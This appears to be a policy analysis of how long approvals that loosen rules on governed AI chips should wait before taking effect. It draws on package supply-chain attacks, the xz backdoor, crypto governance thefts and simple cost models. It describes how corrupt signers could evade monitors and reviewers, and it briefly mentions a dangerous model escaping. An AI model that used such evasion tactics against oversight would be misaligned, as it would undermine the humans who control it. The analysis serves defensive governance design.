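In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from the previous two years. He argued, as Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, that an attacker may prepare for weeks or months, but somebody usually detects a malicious version within days of its release. In eight of the ten attacks, the attackers had less than a week after release, so users who waited seven days before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious one. A fourteen-day wait would have protected them from all but one of the ten attacks.

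The most careful count, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious package versions. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining one.

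In the talk *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, Dreizler (2026), an engineer at the security company Semgrep, lists approximate exposure times for ten incidents, ranging from 30 minutes to four months. Two lasted about a day, so it is unclear whether a one-day wait would have avoided them.

| Source | What it counts | One day | Seven days | Fourteen days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff | 10 attacks, 2024–2025 | – | 8 | 9 |
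| Dreizler | 10 attacks, 2024–2026 | 5 to 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 versions from 12 incidents, 2018–2026 | 36 | 40 | At least 40 |

The three lists overlap, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as the table suggests. Counting versions also gives more weight to attackers who published many at once. A one-day wait would have kept out every malicious version in 10 of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents, or 83%, compared with 88% when counting versions.

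All three lists also include only attacks that somebody discovered. They omit any malicious version that has gone unnoticed for two years, and a short wait would not stop that kind of attack. Santos-Grueiro deliberately excludes attackers who control a project's own publishing process, the closest match to a corrupt signer.

The study does help show why a waiting period, which applies to every version no matter who published it, might succeed where a signature check fails. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has offered a rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions had. The rule flags only 17 of the 41 malicious versions, and the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding such evidence. In a wider set of incidents, attackers published 119 malicious versions through projects' own approved publishing systems, and the rule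 flags none of them. A harmful approval signed with the authority's real key would also have perfect evidence of origin.

### Who goes first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that age limits work "by free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". People without a limit install the malicious version, discover they have been hacked and raise the alarm, which protects everyone who waited. Others asked Woodruff whether the practice would defeat itself, since attacks might start a week later if everybody waited a week.

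Woodruff replied that those who wait mostly depend on security companies, which earn money by finding malicious packages quickly. Registry operators and package maintainers also have reasons to look for them. He added that some users will always want the newest version, so nobody needs to plan for everyone waiting.

The figures in the table can't settle this because they come from a period when many people installed new versions immediately, so they don't show how long detection would have taken with scanners alone. insanitybit (2025) similarly argues in *On dependency cooldowns* that attackers were working against targets that updated quickly, and would change their methods if most targets updated slowly. Datadog, which sells scanning software and recommends age limits, concedes that a patient attacker could write code that does nothing harmful until the wait is over, and that scanners recognise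 only the patterns they have rules for.

The objection is more serious for AI approvals. If every chip enforces the wait, no data centre goes first, so there are no early victims to raise the alarm. People and programs that read the specification have to do all the detection. Woodruff's second reply does not apply, because chips would not let an impatient operator opt out.

Paterson's preferred alternative is closer to what the chips would do. The registry would hold each new version in an *upload queue* for some days before distributing it, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it. It would also notify all the package's maintainers of the coming release, so a maintainer whose password had been stolen would learn of a release she had not made. An approval log could send the same notice to everyone at the signing authority, which would probably expose a stolen key within hours. Woodruff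 agreed that queues would be better than age limits, but thought instant publication would be hard to take away now that people expect it.

### The backdoor that took five weeks to find

The xz backdoor of 2024 is the best-known attack that went undetected for longer than any short waiting period. Most Linux systems include xz, a package that compresses data. According to *Patch fast let it bake* (greg.heffner.live), someone using the name Jia Tan spent two to three years helping to maintain it and earned the right to publish releases. That person then hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. It would have let its owner run commands on many servers through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely.

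The first malicious version appeared in late February, and about five weeks passed before anyone discovered the attack, so neither a seven-day nor a fourteen-day waiting period would have helped. A Microsoft engineer found it after noticing that SSH logins had become half a second slower and investigating why.

Other people had seen symptoms earlier. The new version caused errors in a program that checks how software uses memory, and a programmer at Red Hat, the Linux company, worked with Jia Tan to get rid of them. The programmer had no reason to distrust a colleague with a long record of useful work. People monitoring an approval log could make the same mistake if they asked the signer to explain an odd exemption and got a plausible answer.

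A much longer wait did protect most users. The stable edition of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, takes in new software only after months of testing and had not yet included the malicious versions. The engineer found the backdoor on Debian's "unstable" edition, which receives new software much earlier. insanitybit asks whether discovery would have taken longer if fewer people had been running the new version, and it probably would have. A specification awaiting activation isn't running anywhere, so monitors would not have a slowdown to alert them, as the engineer did.

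Overseers could deliberately create a group of testers who go first. They could let a few isolated test chips, with no dangerous model to run, accept each new specification on the day it is logged, and pay the testers to find harmful programs that the specification lets through.

### Two delays that left time to intervene

A *timelock* is a smart contract that holds an approved change, visible to everyone, for a fixed time before anyone can carry it out. In many projects, holders of the project's tokens vote on the change first, so the voting period gives further notice.

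Yam Finance, a cryptocurrency project with a treasury of more than $3 million, stopped an attack during the vote on the attacker's proposal. The proposal, submitted on 7 July 2022, would have transferred control of the treasury to the attacker's account. According to The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022), the attacker sent the proposal through a chain of contracts, which made it hard for ordinary members to notice, and gathered enough votes for it to count. The project detected the attack two days later.

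A program that announces new proposals in Yam's chat group had recorded this one, but outside security researchers alerted the people with the power to cancel it. The proposal would have run code that nobody had published in readable form, and they treated that as reason enough to cancel it without proof that it was harmful. Reviewers of AI approvals could save days of argument by likewise rejecting, without further inquiry, any specification that depends on an unreadable file.

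The cancellation also relied on a mistake by the attacker. Yam's rules allowed it because the proposer had already sold the tokens and no longer held the minimum number of votes. If the attacker had kept the tokens until the vote closed, the proposal could not have been cancelled this way.

Compound, a lending service, had a less clear-cut success in 2024. Sigma Prime's *Common Vulnerabilities* describes how a large investor known as Humpy tried for four months to win a vote granting his group 499,000 of Compound's tokens, and eventually won because few other holders voted. DL News puts the tokens' value at about $24 million. Compound holds an approved change for two days before it can take effect, and the two sides reached a compromise that led to the proposal's cancellation. The investor's side also benefited, since Compound agreed to share some of its profits with people who deposit its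 tokens.

Humpy's repeated attempts suggest that a signer could also get past reviewers by submitting the same weakened rule every month, with small variations, until the experts stopped reading it carefully.

### Two thefts that went around the delay

A one-day waiting period did not stop an attack on Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay near one dollar. Token holders normally had seven days to vote on a proposal, but an emergency route let a two-thirds majority put one into effect after one day. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals, one of which would donate money to Ukraine. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through *flash loans*, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposals, emptied Beanstalk's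 reserves and repaid the loans, all in seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

The proposals had been public for a day, but nobody stopped them. Even a member watching the vote would have seen no danger, because the majority did not exist until the last moment. During a later attack on another project, a security firm quoted by DL News similarly warned that the attacker might have hidden accounts ready to vote just before the deadline, and advised the project to use its emergency power to stop the proposal immediately.

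Signers of AI approvals cannot borrow one another's keys for a few seconds, but a government that controls several signers could produce a majority almost as suddenly. Monitors should therefore judge the text of a proposed approval before they know whether enough officials will sign it.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no waiting period when it was attacked on 1 April 2026. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reported that thieves took about $280 million. Drift said the attackers had taken over the powers of its Security Council, the group whose signatures authorise changes.

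An anonymous reconstruction, quivercrypto's *Drift Protocol exploit*, states that on 26 March Drift adopted a setup in which any two of five council members could authorise a change with no waiting period (a timelock of zero). The attackers had already obtained signatures from members who did not realise what they were authorising. Transactions signed on Solana normally expire within a couple of minutes, but a feature called a *durable nonce* removes the time limit, so the attackers could hold the signed transactions until they were ready. They sent the two that transferred control at 16:05:18 and 16:05:19 UTC.

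According to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, they then had the platform accept their own token as security for loans, inflated its price, loosened withdrawal limits and borrowed the valuable assets. BlockSec wrote before Drift had published a full account, so details may change. Still, it is fairly clear that with even a one-day timelock, the transfer of control would have been visible for a day before it took effect, and the council members would have seen that they had signed it.

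The same thing could happen with a signing authority that could set the wait for its approvals to zero. The rule that any cut to the waiting period must go through a wait first would have slowed Drift's attackers only if someone had objected to the 26 March change. Signatures collected in advance would be less useful against the chips, because the wait begins when the mirrors publish an approval, not when the official signs it.

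### Two changes that passed review

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where the money came from. In May 2023 its token holders approved a proposal whose author said it used the same logic as one they had approved earlier. The code also contained a function that let the author delete it. After the vote passed, the author deleted the code and put different code at the same address, which still counted as approved. The new code gave the author 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 everyone else held, and so control of the project.

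Voters had time to read the proposal and could have found the extra function, but they seem to have trusted the description instead. A program that compared the two texts would have found the difference immediately, though someone would still have had to understand why a delete function mattered.

Replacing the content after the review, the second half of the trick, also gets around age limits for packages. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) treats the March 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, separately for this reason. The attackers changed what existing version labels pointed to, so the malicious code seemed as old as the labels. In July 2026, PyPI stopped maintainers from adding files to a release more than 14 days after its publication, according to Aviatrix. Chips would resist this trick if the log entry contained a hash of the complete specification and every file it depends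 on.

At Compound, the delay caused part of the damage. At the end of September 2021, an update took effect with a "greater than" sign where the code needed "greater than or equal to". Nobody had caught the error during Compound's normal process of two days' notice, three days of voting and two days of timelock. Compound began to give some users far too many of its own tokens, with about $80 million worth at risk. The founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody had the power to switch the payments off and that any repair would need the same seven days. On 3 October, somebody triggered a routine function that put roughly another $68 million worth of tokens within reach of the faulty code.

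A chip that applied stricter rules immediately would avoid most of this. Stopping the payments would only have removed permissions, so it could have happened without a wait. A full repair also had to resume the correct payments, so it would still have taken a week.

### Which results would recur with AI approvals

| Cause | Cases | Likely with AI approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked in time | Beanstalk's day of notice, the Compound vote of 2024 | Less likely, if someone pays for reviews |
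| People looked and misjudged | xz, Tornado Cash, Compound in 2021 | Yes |
| The delay was missing or bypassed | Drift, Beanstalk, Trivy | Depends on who can change the chips' rules |
| The delay worked | Yam, most malicious packages | Yes, for crude changes and stolen keys |

With only a few approvals a month, experts could read every one, which would prevent most of the failures that happen because nobody looked. Package registries handle far more entries but still remove malicious versions within hours, because programs do the first search and the pattern is usually familiar. For example, code that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger is rarely legitimate.

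When a thief publishes a release to a registry with a stolen password, the real maintainer can settle the matter by saying she did not make it. Monitors of approvals might not always have that help. A signing authority could disown an approval if someone stole its key, but if its own officials had signed the harmful approval, they would defend it, as Jia Tan explained away the errors in xz. The median of 3.1 hours is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast people might deal with a key thief, but a poor one for a corrupt signer.

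Expert readers may not greatly reduce the second kind of failure. Capable programmers were among those who missed the errors in Compound's update and the backdoor in xz, even though they had ordinary code and tests they could run. Readers of a specification would have to imagine all the programs it permits. Monitors of approvals would have one advantage over the reviewers of xz, because they would know to look for a dishonest author.

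Attackers would also choose their methods to suit the wait. Suppose a seven-day wait stopped 98% of attempts with stolen keys, as in Santos-Grueiro's data, and none by insiders as patient as Jia Tan. If the two kinds were equally common, the wait would stop 49% of attempts. If most thieves gave up and four out of five remaining attempts came from insiders, it would stop about 20%, even though it would still stop the same share of each kind.

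## How long should the wait be, and who may shorten it or object?

Seven days is the most common delay for software packages, and the approvals in the earlier examples also waited seven days, but nobody has shown that this is the right length. Tanaka and colleagues caution that their data describe what early adopters chose and do not establish any period as best. Too short a wait lets bad approvals take effect before anyone has judged them, while too long a wait needlessly delays every honest approval.

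### Weighing a missed approval against a day of delay

Suppose an approval is bad with probability *q*, and a bad one does harm worth *H* if it takes effect. Each day of waiting costs *c*, for example because a data centre cannot yet run a useful program. Write *F*(*D*) for the chance that reviewers recognise a bad approval and file a valid objection within *D* days. The expected cost of a *D*-day wait is then

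*qH*(1 − *F*(*D*)) + *cD*

The first term is the expected harm from bad approvals that get through, and the second is the cost of the delay.

The simplest assumption about reviewers is that they catch bad approvals at a steady rate *λ* per day. They then need 1/*λ* days on average, and the chance that they still haven't caught a bad approval after *D* days is *e*^(−*λD*). The cost becomes

*qH* × *e*^(−*λD*) + *cD*

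Lengthening the wait slightly reduces the expected harm at a rate of *λqH* × *e*^(−*λD*) per day and costs *c* per day. It is worth doing until the two rates are equal:

*λqH* × *e*^(−*λD*) = *c*

Solving for *D* gives the best wait:

*D* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*λqH*/*c*)

If *λqH* is smaller than *c*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

As a made-up example, suppose reviewers take two days on average to catch a bad approval, so *λ* is 0.5. One approval in 100 is bad and would do $10 billion of damage, so *qH* is $100 million. A day's delay costs $1 million. Then *λqH*/*c* is 50, and the best wait is 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8 days. Reviewers would still miss 2% of bad approvals. The expected cost per approval is about $9.8 million, with $2 million from harm and $7.8 million from delay, compared with $100 million with no wait.

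Nobody can estimate *q* or *H* accurately, but the best wait depends on them only logarithmically, so it would be just 4.6 days longer if the expected harm were ten times larger. The reviewers' speed matters more, and the authority could measure it with the decoy approvals described earlier.

System administrators face a similar choice when deciding how long to wait before installing a security patch. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs the risk that a new patch is faulty against the risk that attackers exploit the flaw during the wait. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* describes the paper's best time as the point where two curves cross. But the total is lowest where the slopes of the two curves cancel out, which need not be where they cross. In the example above, the harm and delay curves cross at 5.7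 days, and waiting that long would cost about $1.6 million more than waiting 7.8 days.

### Why waiting cannot replace competent review

A steady detection rate implies that reviewers eventually recognise every bad approval, but the programmers who worked with Jia Tan on xz might never have suspected anything without an unrelated slowdown. If reviewers never recognise a fifth of bad approvals, 0.8*λqH* replaces *λqH* in the formula for the best wait. The best wait is then slightly shorter, at 2 × ln 40 or about 7.4 days, because waiting achieves less. The chance of missing a bad approval rises from 2% to 22%, and the expected cost rises to about $29 million.

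Doubling the wait to almost 15 days would lower the chance of a miss to only 20% and raise the cost to about $35 million. If better reviewers could recognise half of the approvals that other reviewers never would, the chance of a miss would fall to 12% and the cost to under $20 million. On these figures, the authority should be willing to pay almost $10 million per approval for the better reviewers.

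A waiting period is almost useless if reviewers are slow. Suppose they took 99 days on average to catch a bad approval, as long as the oldest Fina certificate still in force had gone unreported. With the other figures unchanged, the best wait would be one day, because a longer one would do more harm than it prevented. Reviewers would then miss 99% of bad approvals before they took effect.

Faster reviewers cannot replace the wait either. The model assumes that a bad approval does its harm as soon as it takes effect, but some harm takes longer. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a formula for that race when there is no wait. If harm arrives at a steady rate *α*, reviewers detect the problem at a steady rate *λ*, and stopping it after detection takes a time *m*, the chance of preventing the harm is

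*λ*/(*α* + *λ*) × *e*^(−*αm*)

Suppose the harm takes one day on average, detection takes two days on average, and withdrawing the approval takes half a day. The chance of prevention is then about 20%. Instant detection would raise that chance only to 61%, because the harm might be done during the half-day withdrawal. If detection still took two days on average, a 7.8-day wait would raise the chance to about 98%.

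### Ten minutes or seven days

In a talk, *flexHEG* (2025), the AI alignment researcher David Dalrymple argued that the chips need to accept new rules much faster than this, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could update the rules in response to an AI catastrophe. If one corrupt signer could use the same power to loosen the rules, the midnight approval would reach the chips by 12:10 a.m.

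Dalrymple's safeguards would make misuse harder. The rules would be largely public, though they could contain confidential data for security tests. A group of parties would have to authorise changes, and an update could permanently rule out certain kinds of future rule. Even so, monitors would have only ten minutes to read a bad rule before it took effect.

The power he describes is mostly a power to forbid. Governments could stop chips from running certain computations, but no update could expose the owner's data. Applying stricter rules immediately and delaying looser ones would therefore give him most of what he wants. If a dangerous model escaped, the authority could forbid chips from running it within ten minutes, while the midnight approval would still take effect only after a week.

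*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an operator could still ignore a new rule until the chips' current licences, or permissions to run, expire. Licences would have to expire within ten minutes to bind unwilling operators that quickly, and a short network fault would then stop every honest data centre. Daily licences would be a reasonable compromise, since an operator could evade an emergency rule for at most a day.

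### Cases that the compromise handles badly

Suppose the authority closes a gap in a specification and accidentally blocks a program that hospitals use to read scans. The tightening takes effect at once, but the repair takes a week because permitting the program again loosens the rule.

The chips could let a larger group, say four officials out of five, restore the previous specification without a wait. This would not introduce any permission that monitors hadn't already had at least a week to read. Restoring it could reopen the gap, though, so somebody would have to judge whether the gap or the loss of the hospital program was more dangerous. Rollback protection would have to keep the previous version usable for a limited time, perhaps 30 days.

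A repair that needs a completely new permission would still have to wait. Experience with software patches gives some reason to accept that delay. According to Shostack, who co-wrote the study by Beattie and colleagues, software makers eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. A hurried new permission might also be faulty, and if someone copied a model because of it, nobody could recall the copy.

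A signer could also commit sabotage by tightening the specification. If the new specification were one that no program satisfies, the group of four could restore the old one within minutes. A subtler saboteur might forbid a design that only one company uses. The log would record the change, but the company would lose business until someone reversed it. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar problem between states, where a majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

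Restrictions that skip the wait could therefore lapse after 14 days, restoring the earlier specification, unless the signers confirm the restrictions after hearing objections. An attacker who knew of a gap that a restriction had closed would wait for it to reopen, so the signers would have to confirm genuine repairs before the 14 days end.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a permanent *baseline ruleset* that always allows small-scale computation, which would limit what a saboteur could stop. But *Technical Options* warns that nobody could repair a security flaw in such a fallback without the users' cooperation.

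A stricter specification can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare it with the old one. Connected chips would be safe by then, but operators of disconnected chips could exploit the flaw until the rules on those chips expired.

For tightenings only, the authority could send chips an encrypted specification, log just its hash, and publish the text a day later. The chips would check the proof that the hidden text permits nothing new, which would rule out a hidden harmful permission. Secrecy could still hide sabotage, which is one reason to limit it to a day.

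A flaw in the code that enforces the wait would be harder to fix, because replacing that code takes a full waiting period. During that wait, the authority could only forbid the programs most likely to exploit the flaw, even if some of them were useful.

### Who should hold emergency powers

*SoK: Blockchain Governance* (2022) argues that a system with fixed decision periods also needs a way to recognise urgent matters and settle them quickly. Blockchain projects have tried several ways of doing this. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and examined 52 emergency interventions in detail. The last column of the table applies the times from that study to a hypothetical emergency that does $10 million of damage an hour.

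| Who decides | Typical time to contain the damage | Damage in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | About 30 minutes | $5 million |
| An appointed council | 60 to 90 minutes | $10 million to $15 million |
| A general vote | Days to weeks | $240 million for each day |

In Elem and Talmon's model, the total cost includes the damage, the disruption an intervention causes bystanders, and the trust lost because someone has the power to intervene, even if nobody ever uses it. If the imaginary emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year, key holders save an average of $50,000 to $100,000 a year compared with a council. They are the better choice only if the extra risk that they abuse their power costs less than that. A council saves over $2 million a year compared with even a one-day vote. The figures for votes rest on only five cases, which mostly concern recovering money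 after someone else had contained the attack.

Giving an emergency council a narrow mandate reduces the risk of abuse. The emergency council of Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, can stop payouts of new tokens but cannot freeze customers' deposits. An AI council could similarly be allowed to restrict programs or restore an earlier specification, but not to permit anything new. Beanstalk's emergency route lacked such a limit, so an attacker could use it to take the project's money. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) contrasts that route's minimal delay with Curve's ordinary votes, which require holders to lock up their tokens for a long time.

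*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, leaves open the limits on an emergency committee, including how long its powers should last and how voters should review its actions afterwards. Emergency powers have caused trouble both by lasting too long and by expiring too soon. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. At Balancer, another exchange, the power to pause some older pools of money had expired on schedule when an attacker struck in November 2025, so nobody could stop the theft from them. The team paused newer pools, where the power was still in force. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the system has met stated security tests, and requiring councils to renew their mandates regularly.

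The lending project MakerDAO, now called Sky, gave up its emergency shutdown. Elem and Talmon say such a mechanism is hard to keep because somebody could trigger it maliciously and because unwinding everyone's loans would be enormously expensive.

### Ways to object

Emergency powers deal with rules already in force. A separate question is who can stop a new permission from taking effect during the wait. The table compares five arrangements in which either ten independent reviewers or one second signer reads each approval. In this illustration, each reader has a 50% chance of recognising a bad approval in time and a 3% chance of wrongly objecting to an honest one.

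| Rule | Honest approvals blocked | Bad approvals stopped | People to bribe to be sure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can only comment | 0% | 0%, unless the authority gives way | None |
| Any one reviewer can veto | 26% | 99.9% | 10 |
| Two objections block | 3.5% | 98.9% | 9 |
| Six objections block | Almost none | 38% | 5 |
| A second signer must consent | 3% | 50% | 1 |

*Advisory comments* help an honest authority find its mistakes, but a corrupt signer can ignore them. A *veto* is very hard to defeat by bribery, because one honest reviewer who notices the problem can block the approval, but it also blocks more than a quarter of honest approvals. A *majority vote* avoids false alarms but misses most bad approvals, since several reviewers have to notice the same problem before the wait ends.

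Under *prior consent*, an approval does not take effect until a second signer signs it, so honest users have to wait if she is busy. Under a veto, an approval takes effect even if a busy reviewer never reads it. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a version of prior consent for a system that enforces rules on AI, in which a set number of authorised people must sign any change to the rules. Consent works best when the second signer belongs to a different organisation and reads the text. Signers who trust one another may sign without reading, as members of Drift's council seem to have done.

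Requiring two objections looks best on these figures, but that result depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If all ten learned their methods from the same textbook, they would probably overlook the same gaps, and the chance of stopping a bad approval might be close to 50% under any of the rules.

A single objection could also extend the wait by a week, and the approval would fail only if a second reviewer agreed with the objection. If each day of delay costs $1 million and there is a 26% chance that somebody wrongly objects to an honest approval, this would cost an average of about $1.8 million per honest approval. That is small compared with the expected harm in the example.

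### Holding the system hostage

A veto is more dangerous when the existing rules can expire, as they do under flexHEG, because an approver could refuse to sign an update until the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if the approver has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

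Their remedy is to let a smaller group extend the current rules, and how well it works depends on the size of that group. If the group is large, a few approvers can again threaten to withhold an extension. If it is small, extending old rules in secret becomes easier, but the log would reduce that danger enough to allow a small group. Chips could reject any extension that lacks a recent statement from the mirrors that no stricter specification has replaced the old one.

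If objections apply only to loosening the rules, and the old rules stay in force in the meantime, an objector can no longer shut down the industry, but it can still demand money to withdraw its objection. Suppose a company needs a new approval for a kind of model that its rival already runs. If each day of delay costs the company $1 million, a month's delay would cost it $30 million, and an objector could offer to withdraw for $15 million.

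To make this harder, the rules could require an objector to describe a program that the new specification would wrongly allow. The objector could submit the description confidentially to an independent panel, because publishing it might help attackers. The objection would lapse after 14 days unless the panel upheld it.

Aarne and Petrie note that if all approvers must agree to a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. If they must all agree to a new permission, the most cautious approver decides. A system in which any approver can block loosening and a few officials can tighten immediately would probably become stricter over time, even if most of its members did not want that. The 14-day limit on unconfirmed restrictions would counteract this.

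States might prefer a rule that lets *k* of *n* votes approve a change. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, because others could otherwise combine against it. They put this at *n* − *k* votes, but the state needs one more. For example, if ten of 15 votes are enough to approve a change, a state with five votes cannot stop the other ten.

### Pressure to shorten the wait

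A company that has to wait will count the costs differently from society. Suppose it loses $5 million a day to faster rivals and expects to pay for only $20 million of the expected harm because its liability is limited. With the same two-day reviewers, its best wait is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 days, and it could lobby for that in good faith.

Waiting costs less if everyone has to wait. Suppose $600,000 of the daily $1 million is business lost to competitors who do not have to wait. Under a common rule, the cost to society falls to $400,000 a day, and the best wait rises from 7.8 days to about 9.7. A common rule could therefore set a longer wait than any one country would choose alone. But each country would have a reason to offer its own companies a shorter wait, especially if chips accepted signatures from several authorities.

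Rapid progress in AI would add to the pressure to shorten the wait. Aarne and Petrie expect that the rules might need more frequent updates, and so shorter lifetimes, if the technology develops very fast. A seven-day wait takes up 8% of a three-month lifetime but 23% of a one-month lifetime.

The evidence on whether people shorten waits is mixed. Demand for speed helped defeat the Strict CT proposal for website certificates. The package users Tanaka and colleagues studied raised six delay settings from three or four days to seven and lowered none. But those users had chosen the delay themselves and could exempt anything urgent. When GitHub introduced its three-day default, it exempted security updates and let projects opt out.

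Competitors who want a shorter wait could pay for faster reviews. If reviewers needed one day on average instead of two, the best wait would fall from 7.8 days to 4.6, and the chance of missing a bad approval would halve to 1%. Before shortening the wait, the authority could require both this payment and decoy tests showing that reviewers had become faster.

### Longer waits for riskier changes

The formula also suggests different waits for different changes. The table uses the same two-day average for reviewers and the same cost of $1 million a day.

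| Type of change | Expected harm, *qH* | Best wait | Bad approvals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a number within an agreed range | $1 million | None | All |
| Ordinary new permission | $10 million | 3.2 days | 20% |
| Permission for a larger training run | $100 million | 7.8 days | 2% |
| Exemption from a safeguard | $1 billion | 12.4 days | 0.2% |

Riskier changes may also take longer to judge. If reviewers needed ten days on average to assess an exemption from a safeguard, the best wait would be about 46 days.

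If signers chose a change's category, a corrupt signer would pick the one with the shortest wait, so the chips should assign the category using only criteria they can check themselves. *Technical Options* suggests requiring fewer signatures for changes to numerical settings within a specified range and a larger majority for changes to the whole system. The wait could likewise be shorter for the first kind of change than for the second. The range should be measured from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, a signer could raise a limit by 5% every month, which adds up to 80% in a year.

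Package users have shown little interest in graded delays. Software publishers label each new version as a major, minor or patch release, and GitHub's tool lets users set a separate delay for each. Fewer than 10% of the configurations that Tanaka and colleagues examined had separate delays, which were typically 21 days for major releases, seven for minor ones and three for patches. After projects had adopted delays, the researchers counted 16 removals of these separate settings and no additions. The labels are also unreliable. Tanaka and colleagues cite studies that found changes that could break other programs in releases labelled minor or patch, and a malicious publisher can choose any label.

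A signing authority would probably do better with one wait for nearly everything and a short, carefully chosen list of exceptions. Only five of the package users' configurations in the study exempted particular packages from the delay. Some exempted security-critical libraries that needed quick repairs, which resembles immediate tightening. Others exempted packages from their own organisation because they trusted their colleagues. An AI authority could not safely copy that exception, since its own staff are among the people the wait is meant to guard against.
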